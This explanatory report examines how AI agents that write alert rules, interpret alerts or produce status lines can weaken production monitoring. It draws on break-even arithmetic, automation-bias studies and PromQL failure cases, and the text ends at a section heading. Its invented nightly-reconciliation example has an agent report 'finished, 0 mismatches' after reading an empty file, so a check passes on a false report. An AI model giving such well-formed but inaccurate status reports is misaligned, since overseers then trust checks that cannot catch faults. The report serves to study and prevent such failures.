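# Reliability of AI agent outputs that feed the automated monitoring of production systems

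## How production monitoring works and where AI agents enter it

Production monitoring is the continuous, automatic checking of software while it serves real users. Engineers call this software a production system to distinguish it from the test copies on which they try out changes. A company loses customers and money for as long as a fault in a production system lasts, and no person can watch thousands of measurements day and night, so companies set up rules that check the measurements and trigger an alert to an engineer when something looks wrong. Until recently, engineers wrote these rules and investigated the alerts themselves. Many companies now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that calls tools (a log search, a database query, a command on a server) in a loop to carry out a task.

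AI agents make mistakes, as engineers do. In monitoring, a mistake often means that a warning fails to arrive, and people then assume that nothing is wrong.

### One fault, from telemetry to repair

In this invented example, an online shop's checkout service accepts a customer's basket, sends the card details to a payment provider and records the order. On an ordinary afternoon, customers attempt 200 payments a minute and two fail, mostly because of expired or mistyped cards. At 14:00 an engineer releases a new version that leaves out the currency code on foreign payments. The provider rejects those payments, and failures rise to 24 a minute. The site still loads quickly, and most customers notice nothing.

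The checkout service emits telemetry, the data a running system produces about itself. Telemetry comes as metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number recorded over time, such as the count of payments attempted or failed each minute. A log is a dated line of text about one event, such as a rejected payment and the reason for it. A trace records the path of a single request from one service to the next and how long each step took.

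A monitor is an automated rule that reads telemetry or probes the system from outside, for example by buying a test item every minute, and raises an alert when a condition is met. The shop's monitor divides failed payments by attempted payments and raises an alert if the result stays above 5% for five minutes. Before the release, 2 of 200 attempted payments failed (1%). Now 24 of 200 fail (12%), and at 14:05 the monitoring software sends a message to the phone of the on-call engineer, who is responsible for answering alerts at that hour.

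She begins with triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is, and who should act. She checks the sales figures and sees that orders from abroad have stopped, so the alert is real and she is the one who should act. She then starts root-cause analysis, the search for the fault that caused the symptoms. The logs show that payments were rejected because a currency code was missing, the traces show that the failure occurred at the call to the payment provider, and the list of recent releases includes one from 14:00. She restores the previous version at 14:20. The failure rate drops back to 1% and the alert closes. The shop has lost about 440 payments (22 extra failures a minute for 20 minutes).

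If the threshold had been 15%, the 12% failure rate would not have triggered an alert. This would have been a miss, which is a real fault for which no alert reaches anyone who can act. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor would alert the engineer on many afternoons when a few more cards than usual had expired. These would be false alarms, which are alerts with no underlying fault that needs action. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The detection rate is the share of real faults that a monitor or a person catches.

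Alerts can also be missed after they are sent. Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts* (2026) reported on a 2025 survey of 1,855 operations staff and engineers by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Three-quarters of the UK respondents had suffered outages because of missed alerts, and 13% of respondents worldwide admitted to deliberately ignoring or suppressing alerts. People missed alerts when they ran the monitoring chain without agents, so any comparison with agents has to use that as its baseline.

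### Silence as the normal result

Most software has users who look at its output and notice when it stops making sense. Customers complain when the checkout page breaks, and the finance department sends back a sales report that contains nonsense. A monitor on a healthy system, however, produces nothing for weeks or months, and its users are content with that.

Suppose the 14:00 release also renamed a metric, so the service now records rejected payments under "declined" instead of "failed". The monitor still runs on schedule, but it counts no payments under "failed", so it shows a failure rate of 0% on the dashboard and raises no alert.

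The system can be healthy or faulty, and the monitor can be working or unable to fire. Only a faulty system with a working monitor produces an alert, so an engineer who receives no alert cannot tell from that alone which of the other three combinations she is in. If she concludes that payments are fine because the monitor is quiet, she holds a false assurance, a belief that a system is healthy that looks justified but rests on a check that was wrong or could not have detected a fault.

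Monitors can also break by raising false alarms, but those faults seldom last, because people fix or delete a monitor within days if it wakes someone at three in the morning for no reason. A monitor that can no longer fire disturbs nobody, so silent monitors are likely to be over-represented among the broken ones in an old system.

Programs also act on the absence of alerts. Release software commonly installs a new version on a few servers, waits ten minutes, and continues to the rest if no alert has appeared. A public status page may likewise stay green as long as there are no alerts. In such cases, the software proceeds without anyone checking why no alert appeared.

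### Where agent output enters the chain

Vendors now offer agents for nearly every stage of monitoring. Slides from Cisco's *Building Digital Resilience in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) list separate agents for instrumentation (adding the code that emits telemetry), alerting, troubleshooting, remediation and incident reports. For reliability, it is useful to distinguish agents by how their output is used. An agent can write a check, decide what an alert means, or supply the result that a monitor reads. The last can happen even in a company that has never bought a monitoring agent.

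An agent that writes checks receives a service's code, a sample of its telemetry and perhaps an instruction such as "warn us if payments break". It returns a rule that specifies which metric to read, what threshold to apply, how long to wait and whom to notify. Lin's article for Splunk, *Agentic Observability Is Changing How We Work, and What Matters*, lists recommending baselines (the normal level of a metric) and service-level objectives (targets such as "99.9% of payments succeed") among the jobs for agents. The financial-software company Ramp already has agents write monitors. Once a rule is in place, the monitoring software applies it unchanged every minute. An engineer may read the rule once, when approving it. After that, nobody reads it until it fires, so a rule that cannot fire may never be read again.

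An agent that interprets alerts receives an alert and access to logs, metrics and traces, and judges in prose whether the alert is real or noise, how urgent it is and what caused it. CNCF, the foundation that hosts many open-source cloud tools, published a detailed account of how this works at STCLab, a company that sells software for managing heavy web traffic and has a two-person operations team. Prometheus, a program that stores metrics and evaluates alert rules, raises the alert. A second program, Robusta, attaches error logs and links and posts the alert in the team's chat. The agent, HolmesGPT, reads the alert, picks a tool, reads the result before picking the next one, and posts its findings as a reply under the alert. A short script groups repeated alerts, so about 40 alerts a day lead to about 12 investigations.

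STCLab's engineers used to spend 15 to 20 minutes on the first look at each alert. They now read the agent's summary in under two. The agent improved most because of the runbooks, the step-by-step guides for handling an incident, which STCLab had extended with notes on which data sources do not exist for a given part of the system. Those notes cut wasted tool calls from 16 to 2 per investigation. In a trial on one alert, the same model scored 4.6 out of 5 with the runbook and 3.6 without it, when it pursued three unrelated explanations over more than 20 steps. One alert is too few to support a general claim, but the trial suggests how much a diagnosis can depend on a text file that someone has to keep up to date. If the team began to collect logs where the runbook still lists none, the agent would presumably keep skipping them.

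Because Robusta posts the raw alert before the agent has finished, a wrong diagnosis at STCLab cannot hide the alert, but it can still determine what the engineer does next. The team says roughly 40% of investigations "resolve on their own" because the alert matches a known pattern, such as a program running out of memory. STCLab acknowledges that some investigations reach wrong conclusions but gives no error rate. Engineers used to spend the 13 or more minutes now saved per alert looking at the evidence themselves. An engineer who accepts the summary without opening the logs is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system reports nothing, without checking other evidence.

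An agent's output may also go to another agent. ITmedia's *AIにコードを書かせ放題で大丈夫？* (2026) describes a demonstration at Splunk's conference in September 2026 in which an investigation agent grouped alerts without predefined rules and named a root cause. A second agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, drafted a code change from that diagnosis. A developer approved the change, the software merged it, and the incident closed. The system then stored the episode as memory for later incidents. The developer is the only person in this sequence, and she enters at the end, to review a plausible repair for a cause that an agent chose. If the cause is wrong but the repair is harmless, she has little reason to object, and the stored episode could steer the next diagnosis toward the same wrong cause.

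In the remaining arrangement the agent has no monitoring duties. Suppose the shop has an agent compare its order file with the payment provider's file each night and write a status line that says whether it finished and how many mismatches it found. A monitor reads that line and raises an alert if the status is not "finished" by 06:00 or if there are more than ten mismatches. One night the provider's file arrives empty. The agent finds nothing in it that conflicts with the orders and records "finished, 0 mismatches". The monitor works as designed and raises no alert. The accounts team starts its day assuming that the books agree, and a program that pays suppliers may proceed on the same basis.

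Some conventional scripts make the same mistake. But a script that encounters an unexpected file often stops with an error code, which a monitor can catch, whereas a language model can produce a well-formed status line whatever happened beforehand. Lin makes the related observation that an agent can complete a task while making poor decisions, so that a check for completion passes. Improving the monitor's threshold would not help, because the number is already wrong when the monitor receives it.

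### How common this is

The largest recent source of figures is Splunk's survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries, published in October 2026. Oxford Economics collected the answers in February and March, according to a press release from Splunk's parent company, Cisco (*Splunk State of Observability 2026*, 2026). The figures deserve some caution because Splunk sells monitoring software, agents that diagnose faults, and tools for watching agents. Its sales would benefit from findings that agents are widely used and that companies struggle to supervise them.

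Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reported that 62% of respondents frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke. In Cisco's summary, 20% do so "all the time", though the figure is 32% in the UK. Help Net Security added that more than half cannot measure whether the agents are right. This appears to be based on Cisco's figure of 56%, which is the share of respondents who cannot measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". That figure covers all AI systems, including customer-service chatbots, so the share who cannot check their diagnostic agents could be higher or lower. A somewhat more relevant finding is that 85% called it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could do this effectively.

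Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents saw improvements in mean time to detect, the average delay between the start of a fault and its discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) noted that 36% called the gain significant. However, the average excludes faults that nobody records. If a team finds four faults after 5, 5, 10 and 60 minutes, its mean is 20 minutes. If a retuned monitor misses the last fault and nobody ever records it, the mean falls to under 7 minutes, and the team can truthfully report faster detection even though it missed a fault.

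Help Net Security reports that recovery became slower for 14% of respondents after agents arrived. Infosecurity Magazine writes that agents made issues harder for this group to detect and resolve, which is a more serious complaint. Both articles mention the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's answer, which Help Net Security calls the verification tax. Slower recovery may therefore come from this checking rather than from a bad agent.

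Other vendors' surveys agree, but their samples are weaker. Dynatrace's *New Global Report Finds Enterprises Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* (2026) ranked IT operations and software delivery first among the areas where companies deploy agents, at 72%, but all 919 respondents were leaders already in charge of such projects. They also said that people still verify 69% of the decisions agents make. The evidence on checks that agents write is mainly opinion. IT Brief Australia reported that 92% of respondents to a survey by Grafana Labs (2026), another monitoring company, see value in AI that generates dashboards, alerts and queries, which does not mean they use it. Grafana Labs gathered its 1,363 responses through online outreach and industry events. Cisco's summary has no figure for monitors that read an agent's own status reports.

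Splunk's respondents distinguish between safe and unsafe work for agents. They commonly use agents to find root causes, tune alerts and draft runbooks. Writing new code is the least common use, and about a quarter never let an agent do it. Help Net Security finds the reasoning easy to follow, because a bad alert threshold takes a minute to roll back and bad code in production is a bigger problem. However, someone has to notice that the threshold is bad before rolling it back. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms the same day, but one that is too high, like the 15% threshold in the checkout service, gives no sign until a fault has gone on long enough for customers to report it.

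## When a faulty monitor is worse than no monitor

A monitor that misses some faults can still be worth having, because it catches others and people notice some of the rest. It leaves a company worse off when people trust it so much that they check less carefully themselves, and the company catches fewer faults overall than it would without the monitor.

### False assurance, misses and alert fatigue

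People have false assurance whenever they trust a check that was wrong or would have given the same result during a fault, even if the system is healthy. After the renamed metric stopped the checkout monitor from alerting, the monitor gave false assurance every day, including days when every payment went through. An engineer who believed on those days that payments were working was right, but the lack of alerts was not evidence of that.

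A miss is a real fault that triggers no alert, whether or not anyone believed a monitor covered it. If a company never set up a check on the expiry date of its website's security certificate and the certificate expires, that is a miss, even though nobody was relying on a check. The company may even have put a note in someone's calendar because it knew that no monitor covered the certificate.

Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts after too many of them have proved pointless. It may explain why 13% of Splunk's respondents admitted to ignoring or suppressing alerts. An ignored alert is still logged, and the engineer usually knows that she ignores some. Teams usually respond to alert fatigue by sending fewer alerts, which can create false assurance. An engineer who raises the threshold on a payments monitor to 15% so that it stops waking her may still remember a week later why it is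 quiet. A colleague who takes over from her may not know about the change, and could take a month without alerts as a sign that payments are working.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the checkout service has a fault in 5% of hours, and its monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of the healthy hours. The team believes the monitor detects 95% of faults. If so, over 10,000 hours it stays silent in 25 of the 500 hours with a fault and in 9,310 of the 9,500 healthy hours. When an engineer sees no alert, the chance of a fault is therefore 25 in 9,335, or 0.27%.

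Suppose the monitor actually detects only 40% of faults. It then stays silent in 300 of the 500 faulty hours, so the chance of a hidden fault in a silent hour is 300 in 9,610, or 3.1%, nearly twelve times what the team believes.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence. For a fault rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

chance of a fault after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

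The false-alarm rate has little effect on the result. If false alarms rose tenfold to 20% of healthy hours, the 0.27% would become 0.33%. The result depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which is the number a team is least likely to know because unnoticed faults go unrecorded. The alert history can even mislead, because a monitor that misses more faults makes the service look healthier. The monitor with the 95% detection rate produces 665 alerts in 10,000 hours (475 real and 190 false), while the one with the 40% rate produces 390.

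When the worse monitor raises no alert, the chance of a fault still falls from 5% to 3.1%. An engineer who knew the true detection rate could take this small reduction into account and keep checking the sales figures. Release software cannot do this if its only rule is to continue when no alert appears. If 50 of 1,000 releases are faulty, the software installs 30 of them on every server when it relies on the worse monitor, compared with two or three when it relies on the better one.

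### The break-even point

Let h be the share of faults that people catch when they have no monitor, for instance by looking at sales figures or trying the site themselves. Let h′ be the share they catch, among the faults that the monitor misses, once they rely on it. A monitor with detection rate d and the people behind it then catch d + (1 − d)h′ of all faults. The monitor helps if this total is greater than h, and rearranging gives the condition:

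d > (h − h′) / (1 − h′)

If people catch 60 of 100 faults without a monitor (h = 0.6) but only a fifth of the faults a monitor misses (h′ = 0.2), the break-even detection rate is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. With a monitor that detects 40 of the 100 faults, people find 12 of the remaining 60, for a total of 52, eight fewer than with no monitor. With a monitor that detects 70, people find six of the remaining 30, for a total of 76.

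If people look as hard as they did before, h′ equals h and the break-even is zero, so any monitor helps. If they stop looking, h′ is zero and the break-even is h. A monitor that detects more faults than people used to catch unaided therefore cannot lower the total, however little they look, as long as someone acts on its alerts. If engineers ignore three alerts in ten, a monitor that detects 0.7 of faults has the effect of one that detects 0.49, which is just below the break-even in this example.

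The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to notice a fault the monitor missed as any other fault. But faults that are hard for a monitor to detect are often hard for people too. A team might find that its engineers still catch 20% of all faults by themselves, but only 5% of those that the monitor misses. The break-even then rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

An agent often replaces an older monitoring rule, in which case h must include the faults that rule caught. If the old rule and the engineers together caught 80% of faults, and h′ is still 0.2, the new monitor must detect more than 75% of faults to be an improvement. The monitor that detects 70% was clearly better than no monitor, but if it replaced the old rule, fewer faults would be caught overall.

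Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reaches the same condition for engineers who review an AI-generated list of the hazards of a robot or vehicle, and splits the drop from h to h′ into four causes. In the worked example, engineers working alone find 85% of hazards. With the AI's list in front of them, they consider only 80% of the possible failures, spend 30% of their effort looking beyond the list, and keep 70% of the findings that the list lacks. Their managers, impressed by how quickly the list appeared, also cut the time for the work by 40%. Multiplied together, these factors reduce the engineers' chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed from 85% to under 9%. If the AI finds 65% of hazards, it and the engineers together find 68%.

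Siddique says the AI would have to find 74% to avoid doing harm, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%, and finding 74% would bring the total to only 76%. The four factors are illustrations that nobody has measured in safety engineering, so neither threshold describes a real team. The time cut is still a useful addition because it lowers h′ without changing what engineers think of the tool. Managers can do the same in operations if they shorten the daily dashboard check because a month was quiet.

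### False alarms and lost time

The break-even calculation so far counts only faults caught, but false alarms also do harm because each one interrupts somebody. In the 10,000 hours above, the monitor that detects 70% of faults increases the number caught from 300 to 380 but also raises 190 false alarms. It is worth having if an overlooked fault is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is almost certainly true of payment failures. A monitor that detects 55% catches only 20 additional faults and raises the same 190 false alarms, so an overlooked fault has to be at least 9.5 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify it.

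How long faults last can change the answer in the other direction. Suppose a monitor takes five minutes to detect a fault, people take 30 minutes, and any fault that both miss lasts until customers complain. The table shows how long 100 faults last in total, depending on how soon customers complain.

| | Faults caught | Total fault time if complaints come after 1 hour | Total fault time if complaints come after 10 hours |
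|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60 | 70 hours | 430 hours |
| Monitor that detects 40% | 52 | 57 hours | 489 hours |
| Monitor that detects 70% | 76 | 33 hours | 249 hours |

When complaints come quickly, the weak monitor is better than none, even though people and the monitor together catch fewer faults than people would alone. Its speed on the 40 faults it detects makes up for the eight extra faults that both miss. When complaints come slowly, those eight faults do more harm than the faster detection prevents. A broken checkout page brings complaints within minutes, but wrong amounts in a supplier file may bring none until the end of the quarter. A weak monitor does the most harm where complaints are that slow.

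### Whether people really look less

The formula is arithmetic, but the drop from h to h′ is a claim about behaviour, and psychologists have tested it. They call the failure in question an error of omission, which means that a person does not respond to a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. (People also follow wrong advice from an aid, which is a different error.)

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both h and h′ in one experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the map and gauges never did. The aid did not announce six of the events, which both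 groups could see equally well on their instruments.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events, and students with it missed 2.44. That makes h about 97% and h′ about 59% (the report's discussion gives 65%, which does not fit the average of 2.44). With these figures, the formula gives a break-even of about 93%. The aid announced 94% of events, and even at that rate it barely offset the inattention it caused.

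In the same experiment, students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for the others, even though the aid gave wrong instructions on six. The results differ partly because Skitka counted any response to the six silent events as noticing them, whereas the overall score counts only correct responses. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states in its abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with a highly reliable aid. That does not hold for the whole task in the NASA figures, where students with the aid did worse only on the events on which it failed.

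Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the misses very well. The students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still stopped watching the gauges closely enough. In a second experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second person, nor training about this exact error, nor the word "Verify" on each message from the aid reduced omissions. In a medical setting, however, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that a strong warning about the software's errors reduced over-reliance, though a milder one did not.

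### Missing prompts in breast screening

Students in a flight simulator have little at stake, so a study of trained professionals is more telling. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied people who read breast X-rays for UK screening centres. These readers decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. The study's software prints a copy of the X-ray with suspicious areas marked, and readers are supposed to examine the film before the marks.

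The researchers chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, including 20 cancers that they knew the software had missed. The software had made no mark in nine of those 20 cases and had marked only the wrong places in the other 11. Twenty readers judged the cases with the marked copies. Because these readers overlooked so many cancers, the researchers then gave the same films to 19 other readers without the software, to see whether the cases were simply hard.

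| Cancers in the test set | Recalled by readers with software | Recalled by readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The difficulty of the cases explains only part of the result. Six experienced readers looked at the films again, and from their comments the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on X-ray. Without those six cancers, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

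The two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The first group, which had the software, also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which a missing mark cannot explain, and slightly fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they suggest that the first group may have wanted stronger evidence before recalling anyone. If so, the software caused less of the gap than the table suggests. The gap is still widest for cancers with no marks, as one would expect if readers took an unmarked printout to mean a healthy patient.

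The figures also show why it is risky to assume that the software and human readers miss cancers independently. Readers without the software recalled 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly and about 57% of those it had missed. They had never seen its output, so the cancers it missed must have been harder for people too.

An earlier trial, from which Alberdi and colleagues took their method, used more ordinary cases. Fifty readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software, which detected about 44 of the 60 cancers. On average, the software made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers recalled. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the software detected only a third of the cancers, and using it came with a sharp drop in that share. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, but the cases differed too much between the studies to establish a threshold.

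Ten of the 20 readers who had used the software in the harder test answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed far more. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. An operations team could easily make the same mistake about a monitor that had stopped firing.

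### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find a general level of reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe that analysis and repeat it more strictly. They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers.

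Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored most comparisons as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues kept nine of the 16 studies, dropping most of the others because they did not properly compare a given aid with no aid, and added three new ones. They also measured the size of each difference, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was statistically significant. Their line crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor harms, at 65% reliability. This was close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the harm came from two studies by one research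 group, in which people used the aid for a side task while flying a simulated aircraft, and without those studies the line does not cross zero.

Even those two studies are weak evidence about the effect of missed alarms. Four of their comparisons showed statistically significant harm. In three of them, the aid caught at least 94% of events, but at least a third of its alerts were false. Elsewhere in the data, students did better with an aid that caught only 40% of the signals than with no aid. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of events an aid caught and how much it helped.

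*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a more recent paper, still gives 70 to 75% as the critical range. An operations team should not use that figure as a target for its monitors, because reliability in these studies means the share of all judgements that are correct, including correctly raising no alarm when nothing is wrong. Faults are rare in production, so almost any monitor scores well. With faults in 5% of hours, a monitor that never fires is right 95% of the time. The monitor that detects 40% of faults scores 95.1%, and the one that detects 95% of them scores 97.9%. All three scores are far above the critical range.

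### How far the results carry over

Other experiments found that people rely on aids too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people with a fairly accurate aid performed far worse than they and the aid could have achieved together, mainly because they underused its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes the same tendency across research on diagnostic aids, where people's reliance increases with an aid's reliability, but by less than it should. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) notes that most research on clinical decision support finds that it improves overall performance, though researchers often overlook the new errors it introduces.

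These findings are compatible with errors of omission, because a person can doubt an aid's alerts and still fail to look when it is silent, as Skitka's students did to some extent. Both problems can occur at once in an operations team, where doubt about the alerts lowers the monitor's effective detection rate and neglect during silence lowers h′.

The studies come from a different kind of work. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* that research on people and automation has mostly covered physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and that whether it applies to office work with software is an open question. The laboratory conditions were also unusually favourable to the participants. The readers in the mammography study had every film in front of them, and half the cases contained cancer. Skitka's students had 100 events in a little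 over an hour, on gauges they could not avoid seeing. An on-call engineer may go a week without a fault and has no reason to open a dashboard until an alert arrives, so her h′ could be well below the 59% in the flight experiment.

The share of faults that people would catch unaided, h, may also be low, which makes harm less likely. For most of a system's thousands of metrics, h is probably close to zero. Since the break-even catch rate can never be higher than h, even a poor monitor on an unwatched metric catches more than the company caught before.

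The risk is greater when an agent takes over a check that people did well by hand. An accounts clerk who compares the order file with the payment provider's file each morning will almost certainly notice if one of them is empty. If an agent does the comparison and she reads only its status line, her chance of noticing a fault drops from close to 1 (h) to close to 0 (h′). The agent then has to detect nearly every fault she would have found, or the company is worse off than before.

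## Errors in the checks that agents write

When an agent writes a monitoring rule, one wrong word can reduce the monitor's detection rate to zero. The rule will still load, run every minute and look reasonable to a reviewer.

### From a request to a working rule

Suppose an engineer at the shop tells an agent, "Warn us if payments break." The shop uses Prometheus, the same program that stores metrics and evaluates alert rules at STCLab. A correct rule in its query language, PromQL, looks like this:

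```
expr: sum(rate(payments_failed_total[1m]))
        / sum(rate(payments_attempted_total[1m])) > 0.05
for: 5m
```

Both metrics are counters, running totals that only go up. The function `rate` calculates each counter's average increase per second over the past minute, and `sum` adds the results from all servers. Dividing one sum by the other gives the failure rate. The rest sets the same 5% threshold and five-minute wait as the shop's original monitor.

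Monitoring rules read counters, and agents now write some of the code that emits them. Quesma's *Can AI instrument OpenTelemetry?* tested 14 models on 23 tasks that involved writing such code with OpenTelemetry, a widely adopted open standard for telemetry. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 29% of attempts. Newer models probably do better, but if part of a checkout system emits no telemetry, it can fail without changing any number that a monitor reads.

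The agent then has to decide what "break" means. If it has read the checkout page's code, it may choose to count pages that end in a server error. After the 14:00 release, the payment provider rejected payments while the page itself loaded normally, so this monitor would have correctly shown no server errors but missed the rejected payments.

A check can also use the wrong metric. Sisodia (2026), in *From Natural Language to PromQL*, states that an ordinary cluster of cloud servers has more than 5,000 metrics, and describes a system that picks one in response to a plain-language question. The system scores each of about 2,000 metrics in a catalogue on matching words, suitable type and general importance, then builds the query on the highest-scoring one. At startup it compares the catalogue with the running system, removes metrics that no longer exist and adds new ones at medium priority.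 If a question contains none of the keywords the system knows, it considers only high-priority metrics. A shop's own payment counter would probably be added as a new metric at medium priority, so a question without known keywords, such as "Is anything broken?", could never lead to it, and the system would write a valid query about something else. Sisodia's evaluation covers speed, catalogue statistics and worked examples, but does not measure how often the system picks the right metric.

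Timing errors are harder to see in a finished rule. If the agent leaves out `rate`, the rule divides all failures since the service started by all attempts since then. After 30 healthy days at 200 payments a minute, the 12% failure rate from the 14:00 release would take another 17 days to lift the ratio above 5%. The line `for: 5m` can also hide a fault. If the provider rejects every payment for three minutes out of every ten, the shop loses 30% of its sales, but the failure rate never stays high for five minutes in a row, so no alert goes out.

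An agent can only guess the threshold for a check on failed payments unless it knows that about 1% of payments fail on a normal day, which it cannot learn from the code.

### A misspelt metric

If the agent writes `payment_failed_total` instead of `payments_failed_total`, Prometheus finds no data under the misspelled name and returns an empty result. The result stays empty when it is divided by the number of attempts and compared with 5%. Prometheus raises one alert for each item in the final result, so this check never raises one, even during a fault.

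The correct rule also returns an empty result on a healthy day, because a comparison in PromQL discards every value that does not meet the condition. An agent that runs its new rule once to test it will therefore get the same result whether or not it has spelt the name correctly. To check the name, it would have to run the part before the `>` sign by itself, which should return about 0.01.

Prometheus gives no warning or error when an alert rule has no data to work on, according to *Prometheus alerts and missing data* (Gregorio, 2018). The documentation of *Absent Metrics Operator*, an add-on for Prometheus, gives the example of a rule with the message "Data center is on fire!", which would never trigger if its metric did not exist. Engineers have to add an alert for missing metrics themselves. *Query functions*, part of the official Prometheus documentation, recommends using the `absent`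 function for such alerts. It returns 1 if a metric has no data and nothing if it has any.

Gregorio's tool and the add-on both read existing alert rules and generate an absence alert for each metric in them. This works well against misspellings, since an absence alert for `payment_failed_total` would fire immediately. It does not detect a metric that exists but measures the wrong thing.

A missing time series can also be normal. *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus* (PromLabs, 2023) explains that a count of one particular error code may not exist until that error first happens, so an absence alert would fire on a healthy service. PromLabs suggests filling the gap with a default value. With a default of zero, however, a misspelt rule would always show a failure rate of 0%. That looks more convincing on a dashboard than a blank panel, so an agent that adds defaults everywhere to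 get rid of "No data" messages would make its own spelling mistakes harder to find.

### A region lost in the total

In the second example, the agent has spelt everything correctly. The shop sells in several regions, and one of them accounts for 4% of its traffic, or eight of the 200 payments a minute. If every payment in that region fails and the other 192 payments fail at the usual rate of 1%, the overall failure rate is (8 + 1.92) / 200, or 4.96%.

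That rate is just below the 5% threshold. In some minutes, a few more cards than usual will be declined elsewhere and the rate will pass 5%, but the alert fires only after five such minutes in a row. If ordinary failures occur at random, that would take about nine and a half hours on average. For a region with 3% of the traffic, the rate would be 3.97%, and the alert would take far longer.

The fix is to replace `sum` with `sum by (region)` in both halves of the query, so that Prometheus calculates a separate failure rate for each region. The broken region then shows a 100% failure rate and triggers the alert after five minutes. The agent has to know that the metric has a "region" label and that the shop cares about regions, but the request "warn us if payments break" includes neither fact.

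The corrected rule can still miss problems. At night, the region may go several minutes without a payment attempt. A minute with no attempts has no failure rate, so the count of five minutes starts again. If customers in the region cannot reach the checkout, they make no attempts. The region then adds nothing to the total failures or the total attempts, and the overall failure rate returns to 1%.

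The same thing happens when the servers in a region stop reporting. Grafana Labs' *Handle missing data in Grafana Alerting* calls missing data one of the most common issues in troubleshooting alerts and notes that alerts won't fire when it occurs. Aggregating the data does not help, because a sum or average over no data is also empty, as the Prometheus specialists at Robust Perception point out. An absence alert on the payment counter would not fire either, since `absent` returns nothing as long as any other region still reports. The shop would also need a rule for a sudden drop in attempts in each region.

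### Queries that run and queries that are right

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PromCopilot*, measured how often models make such mistakes. They wrote 280 questions about an open-source demonstration system with 209 metrics, such as which of the servers that run the order service has the most free memory. Engineers from Alibaba checked the questions and the correct queries. The researchers then tested models on 230 of them and scored each generated query in three ways: whether Prometheus accepted its syntax, whether it used exactly the right metrics, and whether it was equivalent to the correct query. PromCopilot is their own system, which looks up the relevant metrics and the layout of the software and passes both to the model. The results for GPT-4-Turbo were:

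| What the model received | Valid syntax | Right metrics | Right query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 86.1% | 28.3% | 2.6% |
| The question and 10 similar solved examples | 96.5% | 77.0% | 37.4% |
| PromCopilot, without the layout of the software | 95.2% | 90.9% | 12.2% |
| PromCopilot | 96.1% | 91.3% | 69.1% |

Valid syntax is almost no evidence that a query is right. The third row is the most relevant to the lost region. In that row, the model nearly always chose the right metrics, but its queries were still wrong seven times out of eight because it failed to identify which servers and services the question referred to.

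GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and these percentages should not be applied to current agents. But the model lacked information about one particular system, which a better model could not guess either. An agent with access to Prometheus can look up metric names and labels, though it may not do so.

In a more recent test, Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026) gave 29 model variants access to a working monitoring system and ran each on 63 tasks, three times per task. Where possible, it compared the numbers in an agent's answer with those from a reference query. The agents did relatively well at querying Prometheus and worst at editing dashboards. Many models solved a task at least once in three attempts, but far fewer did so every time. An agent usually writes a monitor only once, so the lower score, for solving a task on all three attempts, is the relevant one here.

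Both tests check whether a query returns the right numbers. An alert rule also needs a threshold and a duration. Even with a correct query, a 15% threshold would have missed the 14:00 fault. None of the five task types Grafana Labs lists involves writing an alert rule.

### A thousand monitors at Ramp

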